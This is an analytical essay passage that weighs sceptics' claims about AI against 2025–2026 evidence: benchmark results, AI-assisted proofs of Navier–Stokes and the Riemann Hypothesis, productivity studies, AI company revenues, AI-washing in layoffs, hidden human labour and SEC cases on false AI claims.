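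Bender and Koller had tried their prompts on GPT-2. In May 2020 OpenAI described its successor, GPT-3, which was still a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense. Given some worked examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and got about 80% of three-digit sums right. OpenAI searched the training text for those three-digit sums and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

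LeCun's prediction failed less clearly. He argued that no text explains what happens to an object on a moving table because everybody finds it obvious, and that even a "GPT-5000" would therefore never learn it. Within about a year OpenAI's models answered the question correctly, but by then people had discussed it widely online, and the models may have trained on those discussions. LeCun still holds his broader view about the physical world. When Musk announced in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that cars still could not drive themselves everywhere, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). One reader objected that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun's reply is a fair answer to Musk, but it doesn't support his earlier claim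 about the table.

Marcus's prediction of a "wall" is hard to judge because he named no test result that would count as one. His essay argued that larger networks would remain unreliable and that progress required combining them with symbolic software, which follows explicit rules. GPT-4's release a year later contradicted a literal reading of the title. Marcus has a better case on reliability, since models still invent facts, and on symbolic software, since the mathematical results of 2026 depended on it.

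His bet with Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is more exact. The ten tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing a book that could win a Pulitzer Prize, and converting any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that software can check. Brundage wins if AI can do eight. AI looks much closer to converting proofs than it did in 2024, because OpenAI now has models that convert long proofs written by other models. But papers written by people leave out many steps, and "any proof" is a high standard. With a year to go, neither man has won.

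LeCun's "never" was a mistake in a way that the superforecasters' 10% was not, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The Brier score, a common penalty for forecasts, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome. The superforecasters scored (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, while someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25. That is a bad result on one question, but it is weak evidence of how good a forecaster is who has answered hundreds. People who took AI seriously, including Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, also underestimated how fast it would improve at mathematics.

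### Test scores since 2025

AI models have improved rapidly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. The research group Epoch AI runs a benchmark called FrontierMath, whose hardest level, Tier 4, contains research problems that could take a specialist weeks. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly in 2025, a perfect model would still have scored 58%. Another concern is that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and has had access to many of its problems and answers, although Epoch keeps some back.

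The ARC Prize Foundation sets puzzles that most people can solve and that are meant to resist memorisation. ARC-AGI-2 shows a few examples of a pattern of coloured squares and asks for the next one. Leading models scored in the low single digits on it in spring 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. The foundation then released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, on which the best model scored 0.5%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the software around it. It scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation uses the lower figure to compare the model with others.

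METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to relate to work. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, that length was about 3.5 minutes. For GPT-5 in August 2025 it was 214 minutes, and for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 it was at least 16 hours. METR later found that a modelling choice had inflated recent values by up to 20%, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

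Half the time is a low standard for most jobs. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. METR's method fits a curve on which

odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Putting in 289 minutes for h and 27 for t gives a k of about 0.58, and the same curve puts 90% reliability at roughly 7 minutes. That last number is an extrapolation and may be well off. It does show how a critic who tried the model on routine work and an enthusiast who watched it finish an afternoon's programming could both have described it accurately.

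### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann Hypothesis

Benchmark problems have known answers. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled a question of Paul Erdős's that had been open for 80 years, and in September it claimed a Millennium problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (its resistance to flowing, high for honey and low for water), and f any outside force, such as stirring. Viscosity tends to smooth the flow out. The question is whether it always does, or whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had found a flow that breaks down. It published a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every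 step of an argument. The flow is a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays finite.

About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, roughly a century of running time for a single agent, and another model spent 17 hours on the Lean version, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. There was also a quarrel over credit. OpenAI had heard rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had resolved a related problem. It later acknowledged their priority on that problem, which concerned the Euler equations, the version of Navier-Stokes without viscosity.

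Sources differ on whether the Navier-Stokes Millennium problem is solved. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two say that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, and the other two say that a flow can break down when an outside force is allowed. OpenAI claims to have proved the second pair, with a smooth force, as Mint explains in *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*. If its proof is right, it answers the problem as written but leaves open whether a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the matter as settled, while Conover (2026), in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, was more careful. The institute had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it.

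On November 20 Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims the stronger result, a breakdown with no outside force. Five days later, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, so other people could not yet check the proof.

The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. It concerns the function

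ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

where s may be a complex number, which has two parts. The sum settles on a finite value only when the first part is greater than 1, so mathematicians use other formulas to extend the function to every other s except 1 itself. The places where the function equals zero determine how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a known estimate. Apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the hypothesis puts every zero on a single line, where the first part of the complex number is exactly ½. Computers had already confirmed this for trillions of zeros, as Hindustan Times describes in *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, but there are infinitely many, so no amount of checking could prove it.

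Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, more than anyone could read, so volunteers tested the code. Lean does not check whether the statement being proved is the one mathematicians care about, so the volunteers took the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and used two independent programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, including two that have been mathematically proved never to accept a false proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities a day after the announcement, certified the result with "full confidence".

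These checks also bear on the interest claim. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the news because it was about to sell shares to the public for the first time. He asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce the proof, as Mint reports in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But the people who ran the checkers did not have to trust Anthropic, so its interest gives no reason to doubt the proof. That interest is a reason for some caution about Alpöge's account of who did what, since only he and Anthropic can say how accurate it is. He writes that he steered the work towards a simpler setting he already understood, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line" and supplied key steps.

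### What the proofs say about the capability claim

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used an AI told to prove the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of a machine that might consume the solar system for computing power. After Alpöge's announcement, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named the hypothesis in advance as a warning sign more often than any other mathematical result (quoted by Zvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). This comes close to the kind of test that could refute a claim that AI will "never" do something, although the people who named it were worried about AI, and those who dismiss AI had not agreed to the test. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) recounts how some accounts with large followings spread a claimed refutation of the proof that experts did not uphold. Still, it is hard to think of a meaning of "impressive" in use before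 November 2026 that would exclude this proof.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that people were misreading it. He thought AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptional mathematician had guided the work for months. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI did everything, but a weaker defense of the original claim that such programs would never do anything impressive, with or without help.

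Marcus's stronger argument is that the result may not carry over to other fields. Claude worked with Lean, which checks proofs, and Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines that people had written over years. Nothing comparable exists for a business plan or a diagnosis. Marcus compared the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, which didn't lead to much outside chess. The comparison understates the range of a system built on a language model, since the same kind of model also writes code and answers questions, which Deep Blue could not do. But he is right that success in mathematics doesn't show how well a model will do where nobody can easily check its answers.

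Other critics object that the proof has taught nobody anything. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* reports that the mathematician Eugenia Cheng compared the achievement to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which is good engineering but isn't mountaineering. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that mathematicians had made a similar complaint about the Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet understand parts of his argument. If De Toffoli and Duede are right, his files may not count as a proof, but they still establish that the hypothesis is true, which nobody had managed in 167 years. Alessandro Maria Masullo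 has written a rival manuscript of more than 900 pages without AI, but he says it is far from ready.

The institute has not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize. Its president told the BBC that the rules predate AI. The rules also require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* in International Business Times. No prize for any of these results can come before late 2028, so the lack of one until then will not be evidence that the proofs are wrong.

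OpenAI's other results are harder to judge. In October it released about 700 at once, from a model the public cannot use. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor how often the model failed. Those omissions don't affect the validity of results that have a sound Lean version, because a checked proof is valid however many attempts failed before it. But they make it much harder to predict how the model would do on the next problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

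Later that month, OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem, which asks for a rigorous foundation for the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. On November 10, five outside physicists chosen by OpenAI said they were satisfied that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not made public. The other half of the problem, known as the mass gap, remains open. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the problem, guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", though he added that he might sound foolish.

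### Research without a proof checker

In the laboratory sciences, even the AI's contribution is harder to establish. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*. The enzymes may be equally new and useful either way. But if the researchers had already done much of the work, the case is evidence that Claude can assist experts but only weak evidence that it can make discoveries. A Lean file can't settle such a dispute because it can't show what each side knew at the time.

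Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They took research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have seen the answers in training. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering. The researchers who had written the original papers judged both attempts and rejected them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

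The study covers only two cases, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please, but the pattern is still informative. The agents' engineering would have been impressive a few years earlier. They failed at less easily defined work, such as deciding what is worth testing and whether a result supports the conclusion, which no program can mark correct or incorrect. The models were also older than the ones behind the autumn's proofs, so a critic who relies on the study should expect someone to repeat it with newer models.

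### Programmers and companies

The best-known evidence that AI doesn't help comes from METR. In early 2025 it recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects and gave them 246 real tasks from those projects. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

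The trial is strong evidence that people can be badly wrong about whether a tool speeds them up, a finding that applies well beyond programming. It is weaker evidence about AI in general, since these programmers knew their code extremely well and used the models of early 2025. METR started a larger version that August. In February 2026 it reported that ten of the original programmers now seemed to finish about 18% sooner with AI, while newly recruited ones finished about 4% sooner. Neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR also warned that its method was becoming unreliable, because many programmers left out of the study tasks they refused to do without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the true time saving was larger.

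Faster coding doesn't have to produce more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but raised software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise correspondingly, according to a summary that MIT Sloan published in September 2026. A simple calculation shows how the first two numbers can fit together. Suppose writing code accounts for 35% of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The whole job then takes

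0.65 + 0.35 / 2.8 = 0.775

of the original time, and the team can publish about 29% more. The remaining work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing on changes, sets the limit. The missing downloads are a different problem, because users have only so much attention for new programs. A critic can fairly use this study against claims that AI has transformed the software industry. It cannot support the claim that the tools do nothing.

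Many critics instead cite a report from a project at MIT, *The GenAI Divide* (2025), for the claim that 95% of companies' AI projects fail. The figure is based on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses and a review of about 300 publicly described projects, and it covers only AI tools built for a particular task. According to the report, about 60% of organisations had looked into such tools, 20% had tried one out, and 5% had one in regular use with a measurable benefit. The 95% therefore includes organisations that never tried one. Among those that did, one in four succeeded, so the failure rate was 75%, which is still high. General chatbots did better, with about 40% of organisations reporting that they had put one into use.

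McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice about AI, surveyed companies again in August 2026. Among those with revenue above $1 billion, 40% reported that they were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own estimates, which can be far off, as those of METR's programmers were. If accurate, they suggest that large companies have adopted agents faster than they have learned to profit from them, as factories once did with electric motors.

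### What customers pay

The dismissal includes a prediction that most people will never pay for AI and that investors will lose their money. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and about $4.6 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion. The company lost $80.7 billion in those six months, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, recorded because notes that can be exchanged for the company's shares had become more valuable (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026). The loss from running the business was $693 million.

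OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $10 billion, compared with about $17 billion for Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which notes that the two companies have calculated revenue differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, so the company spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received. About 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users. The critics' forecast that most people would never pay is correct so far, at least for ChatGPT, although the small share who do pay bring in a lot of money.

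These quarterly and half-year figures can't be assumed to be audited. OpenAI's come from unnamed people who described a presentation to investors. Anthropic's are in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the company faces legal penalties if it misleads investors there. But interim figures in such filings are normally unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy. Reports based on leaks can differ widely. In late September Axios put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion a year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) puts it at about $50 billion, unchanged for two months, and adds that the quarter's performance was almost 20% below the company's projections. The lower figure is more consistent with quarterly revenue of $10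 billion.

Revenue on this scale is good evidence that customers find the products worth buying. It doesn't show that they are better off, since METR's programmers would probably have paid for the tools that were slowing them down. It also doesn't show that investors will recover their money. Anthropic's sales growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, and the filing warns that losses will continue. Marcus still thinks the industry isn't profitable enough to justify the investment. He could be right even though a language model has helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, because a technical achievement doesn't guarantee that the investment will pay off.

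## Company records on layoffs, hidden labour and false claims

Companies that don't sell AI can still gain from other people's belief in it. On KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Emily Bender called AI "a very useful excuse for doing layoffs" that managers may already have wanted, though she added that some managers seem to sincerely believe in it. Critics call such an excuse AI washing, a term for crediting AI with something it did not do. The term echoes "greenwashing", and as Jacobs explains in *The new corporate alibi*, it first described products marketed as "AI-powered" that used little machine learning. AI washing is harder to prove in layoffs, which can have several causes at once, than in products, which either contain the software or don't.

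### Why an employer would blame AI

Employers that credit AI for layoffs can present them as progress instead of admitting that sales are weak or that they hired too many people during the pandemic. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, calls this a "very investor-friendly message" in Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?*, which also reports that many of the technology industry's 700,000 job cuts since 2022 corrected earlier overhiring. Investors sometimes reward talk of AI. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600% after it announced plans to move from footwear to AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026).

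Some US companies may also blame layoffs on AI because it is politically safer than blaming tariffs. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale University, argues in The Week's *Companies are increasingly AI washing* that some companies hesitate to blame tariffs because they fear the Trump administration's reaction.

In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers by Resume.org, a website for job seekers, 59% admitted that they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial trouble. The survey doesn't show that 59% of such explanations are false, because managers can emphasise AI's role without inventing it. The Daily Upside's *With AI Washing, C-Suite Lets Tech Take the Credit (and the Blame)*, which reports the survey, also notes that Sam Altman thinks some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.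 His remark carries some weight because OpenAI benefits when employers believe that AI can replace staff, although he may also not want the public to blame his products for unemployment.

### How many cuts employers attribute to AI

The usual layoff figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It adds up the job cuts announced by US employers and records the reasons employers give. The table compares the first eleven months of 2025 and 2026. The 2025 figures are in ConsumerAffairs' *Here’s why it’s so hard to find a job* (2025). The 2026 total is in the firm's own *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), and the 2026 reasons are in *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German article for investors.

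| Announced US job cuts | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Artificial intelligence | 54,694 (4.7%) | 142,393 (20.6%) |
| Market and economic conditions | 245,086 (20.9%) | 155,638 (22.5%) |

Cuts attributed to AI rose by about 88,000, while cuts attributed to market and economic conditions fell by about 89,000. This could mean that employers relabelled the same layoffs, or that business improved while AI replaced more people. Blumenfeld reports that hiring plans rose by 36%, which is consistent with an improvement in business. The totals can't distinguish these explanations because they don't show which employers moved from one reason to the other. AI's share of all cuts also rose partly because the total fell, as government cuts dropped by 92% after the federal reductions of 2025.

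The monthly figures give more reason for doubt. Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026) reports that employers attributed 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026. This was 40% of that month's cuts and the highest number since Challenger began tracking the reason in 2023. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) reports that the number fell to 1,265 in October and rose to 20,992 in November. A few large announcements, and what executives choose to say in them, can change the count a great deal, so the 97% drop from May to October does not mean that AI became that much less useful.

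Deciding what counts also takes some judgement. In Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that Procter & Gamble and Allstate had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" large November cuts to AI. Procter & Gamble plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030, so job cuts announced in one month may take several years, or never happen if the company changes its mind.

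Even if all 142,393 of these cuts over eleven months took place, they would make up less than 1% of US layoffs and discharges, which normally exceed 1.5 million a month. First-time claims for unemployment benefits, which rise quickly when layoffs do, fell to 181,000 in the week of Thanksgiving 2026, the lowest since 1969. The announcements could still understate AI's effect, because they leave out employers who stop hiring and let staff numbers fall as people leave. IBTimes UK makes the same point about a Goldman Sachs estimate of 208,000 AI-attributed cuts between May 2023 and October 2026.

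### Telling an excuse from a cause

Challenger's firm and Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements, want employers who cite AI to name the work it will change, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). An employer with working software should find this easy, and should also be able to show that the software was in use before the jobs went. On the second point, the evidence favours the critics. The research firm Forrester says that many companies announcing AI layoffs "do not have mature, vetted AI applications ready to fill those roles". When Harvard Business Review surveyed more than 1,000 executives in December 2025, over 600 said their organisations had cut staff in anticipation of AI's effects, while only 2% reported major cuts because of AI already in use.

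Cutting staff in anticipation of AI is different from lying about the reason. An executive who expects AI to take over a team's work next year may be sincere and wrong, like the boss in Doctorow's argument who believes a salesman. In PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries*, Peter Cappelli, a professor at the Wharton School, is sceptical because the replacement these companies describe "hasn't happened yet". Although it may make no difference to the person who loses the job, a sincere mistake is not a cover, so it counts against the interest claim.

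What happens to the work after a layoff is often more revealing than the announcement. If software has taken the work over, few people should still be doing it. In November 2026 the Australian airline Qantas announced that it would cut 850 jobs in an "AI-driven overhaul" while moving some corporate functions overseas. *The AI layoff question* (Duneja, 2026) reports that the union accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs". The union has its own interest in the dispute, and AI may do part of the work. But the work Qantas moves overseas still needs people, so lower wages explain those cuts better than automation does.

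In July 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Bank said that a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls to its staff and that the bank no longer needed 45 people. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been wrong. The admission is strong evidence against the original claim, because the bank could count its calls, but it doesn't show whether managers knew the claim was false when they made it.

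Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known case of a company turning back to human staff after adopting AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

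Klarna's AI assistant did part of the work, and the company kept using it for most chats, though critics often cite Klarna as proof that the assistant was a sham. The better criticism is that the number of chats doesn't measure how well customers were served. There are also signs that Klarna had other motives for cutting jobs and promoting AI. It had laid off about 10% of its staff in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public while it advertised its savings from AI.

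Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse more than half of the layoffs they attribute to AI. This forecast will be hard to check because a company can rehire under another job title or through a contractor. If it proves right, it will support the critics' account of employers replacing translators and then rehiring them.

AI can also cause layoffs without doing the work of the people laid off. Many analysts believe that Amazon cut 16,000 jobs in January 2026 partly to free money for its investment in AI, although Amazon gave bureaucracy as the reason. Andy Challenger said in a statement quoted by CBS News that "the money for those roles" is being replaced whether or not the jobs are. Chegg, which sells homework help, cut 45% of its workforce in October 2025 and cited the "new realities of AI", by which it meant lost traffic and revenue. Chegg's customers had left, many of them for chatbots,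 but no program had taken over its employees' work. The customers' move to chatbots is evidence against the claim that the technology is useless.

Layoffs are hardest to judge when AI could be either an excuse or a real cause. Early in 2026 Block, a payments company, announced that it would cut nearly half its workforce. Its chief financial officer said the business was accelerating and that smaller teams could use AI to automate more work. But Block had more than tripled its staff between the end of 2019 and the end of 2023, so it may have been correcting for overhiring. AI is also a plausible cause, because programmers make up much of such a company and even sceptical analysts accept that AI has changed programming.

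Comparisons between similar companies would be better evidence of how many layoffs AI caused than any announcement. Suppose insurers that automated their claims handling cut 12% of their staff, while otherwise similar insurers cut 9%. AI would account for three percentage points, or a quarter of the automated insurers' cuts, even if those companies attributed all of them to AI. However, it is hard to find employers that differ only in their use of AI.

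Companies may also explain the same layoff differently to different audiences. Since March 2025, New York State's official layoff notice has included a box for employers to tick if technological innovation or automation was a reason. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices had ticked it, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, whose leaders had spoken publicly about AI and staffing. This suggests that executives' statements to investors are not a reliable record of why people lost their jobs, though it doesn't prove that AI played no part. Companies may have left the box blank to avoid questions from officials.

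### What payrolls and vacancies show

Researchers can look at hiring instead of company announcements. In a Federal Reserve note, *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) found no fall in job postings at the firms or in the industries that use AI most. They concluded that AI did not "even modestly" drive the general slowdown in postings after the pandemic recovery. However, they looked at total postings and warned that some groups of workers may still have suffered.

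A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research similarly finds that employment is fairly stable in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that online postings for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the previous year. Firms that bought AI for business use increased their staff by 10% in the next two years, and those that spent the most per employee accounted for the growth. AI may not have created those jobs, because a growing firm has more money to spend on software. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the spending-management company Ramp, acknowledged in Fortune (2026) that many of the firms in his study were already growing fast before they adopted AI, but said they grew even faster afterwards. He thinks large technology companies are blaming AI for layoffs that correct their own overhiring, while AI users that didn't overhire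 continue to expand.

Surveys of employers also suggest that AI has led to few job cuts. In one by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, 11% of employers that used AI had reduced their workforce in the past year, and only a fraction of those named AI as a major reason. Employers that used AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff, according to People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026). In another survey, reported by The Irish Times (2026), executives in the United States and Europe expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7% over three years.

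*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) suggests two reasons why headcounts at big American companies may not show massive layoffs: the companies may be cutting some roles while hiring for new ones that involve AI, or the job losses may come later. The second explanation is reasonable because firms reorganise slowly, but critics can fairly object that it is impossible to refute if the losses are always predicted for the following year.

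The best evidence so far that AI affects employment concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University study payroll records, which are not written to impress investors. The August 2026 update to their 2025 paper, "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", found no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Such a shortfall can leave total employment in those occupations almost unchanged. If people in that age group hold a tenth of the jobs in an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them reduces the total by only about 2%.

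Lambert and Schindler offer remote work as another possible explanation for the gap. Many of the jobs in which people use AI most, such as programming and customer service, can also be done from home, and beginners may be harder to train when experienced staff work remotely. It would help to compare remote jobs in which AI is little use with in-person jobs that AI can assist. If the young are losing ground mainly in the first group, remote work is the better explanation, and if mainly in the second, AI is.

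Neither explanation much supports the idea that companies use AI as an excuse. A company has little reason to invent a public excuse for not hiring a graduate, and most such decisions are never announced. The idea is most plausible for large, well-publicised cuts at companies that had grown too fast, which are also the cuts that shape public opinion.

Some critics add that the layoffs don't pay off. *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Gartner study in which 80% of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforces, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. This is a good argument against copying the layoffs, but it provides little evidence about motive, since an honest attempt to replace people with software can also lose money.

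### People behind the machine

A company can also make AI look more capable by hiding the people who do its work, a practice Astra Taylor named "fauxtomation". These people are doing the job that the seller credits to software if the product would stop working as soon as they stopped. Software that people only helped to train may still do the job by itself.

Amazon's "Just Walk Out" shops are a disputed case. Customers pick up what they want and leave, and Amazon uses cameras and sensors to work out the bill. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon relied on about 1,000 people in India to review transactions and label video. According to the site's source, about 700 of every 1,000 sales had needed human review in 2022, far more than Amazon's target. Amazon was removing the system from its Fresh supermarkets in the US at the time, and many people concluded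 that the system had been a trick.

Amazon denied this. Dilip Kumar, the executive in charge, wrote in a company post that month that nobody watched shoppers live to produce their receipts. He said that staff labelled video to improve the system and checked a "small minority" of visits when the software could not reliably identify the purchases. The accounts don't completely contradict each other, since a high rate of review in 2022 could have fallen by 2024. The Information relied on one person for its figure. Amazon could have largely settled the matter by publishing the share of receipts that people checked, but it gave no figure. The case supports the claim that customers knew little about the human work involved, but not the popular version, in which workers in India simply watched people shop and typed up their bills.

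Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, was falsely accused of having 700 engineers in India pretend to be its AI assistant, Natasha. The company had promised that Natasha would make building an app as easy as ordering a pizza. When it collapsed in May 2025, the claim about the engineers spread online and then through news outlets. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, corrected the claim after talking to former employees. Builder.ai did employ many programmers to build its customers' apps, but it also had a team that built real AI tools on top of commercial language models. People writing code by hand could not have passed for a program that replies in seconds.

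The company still deserved criticism. In 2019, when it was named Engineer.ai, The Wall Street Journal reported that it exaggerated how much of its work AI did. Before its collapse, it cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about a quarter of that. The false story about the company is also a warning for critics, because it spread so easily partly by confirming what many people already believed about AI.

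Most of the labour behind chatbots is done before a customer types anything. OpenAI's 2022 paper on its InstructGPT model describes hiring about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's attempts. OpenAI later used the same training method for ChatGPT. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya, employed by the contractor Sama, had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text. OpenAI confirmed that Sama's employees had contributed to the filter.

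The labour behind chatbots supports the critique of AI's present harms much better than it supports the claim about AI's capabilities. Bender and Hanna's remark that "AI is always people" is true of this work, and the pay and conditions are a serious complaint. But the workers in Kenya were not writing ChatGPT's replies, and the model would keep answering if they all left, although OpenAI might have trouble improving it.

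### False claims to investors

Regulators can demand internal documents that journalists rarely see, so enforcement cases give the clearest evidence of AI washing. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had claimed it used its clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed, but according to the SEC's order, it had no such capability. It told SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never built an algorithm to use the data, yet it continued to advertise one. Global Predictions had falsely described itself as the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

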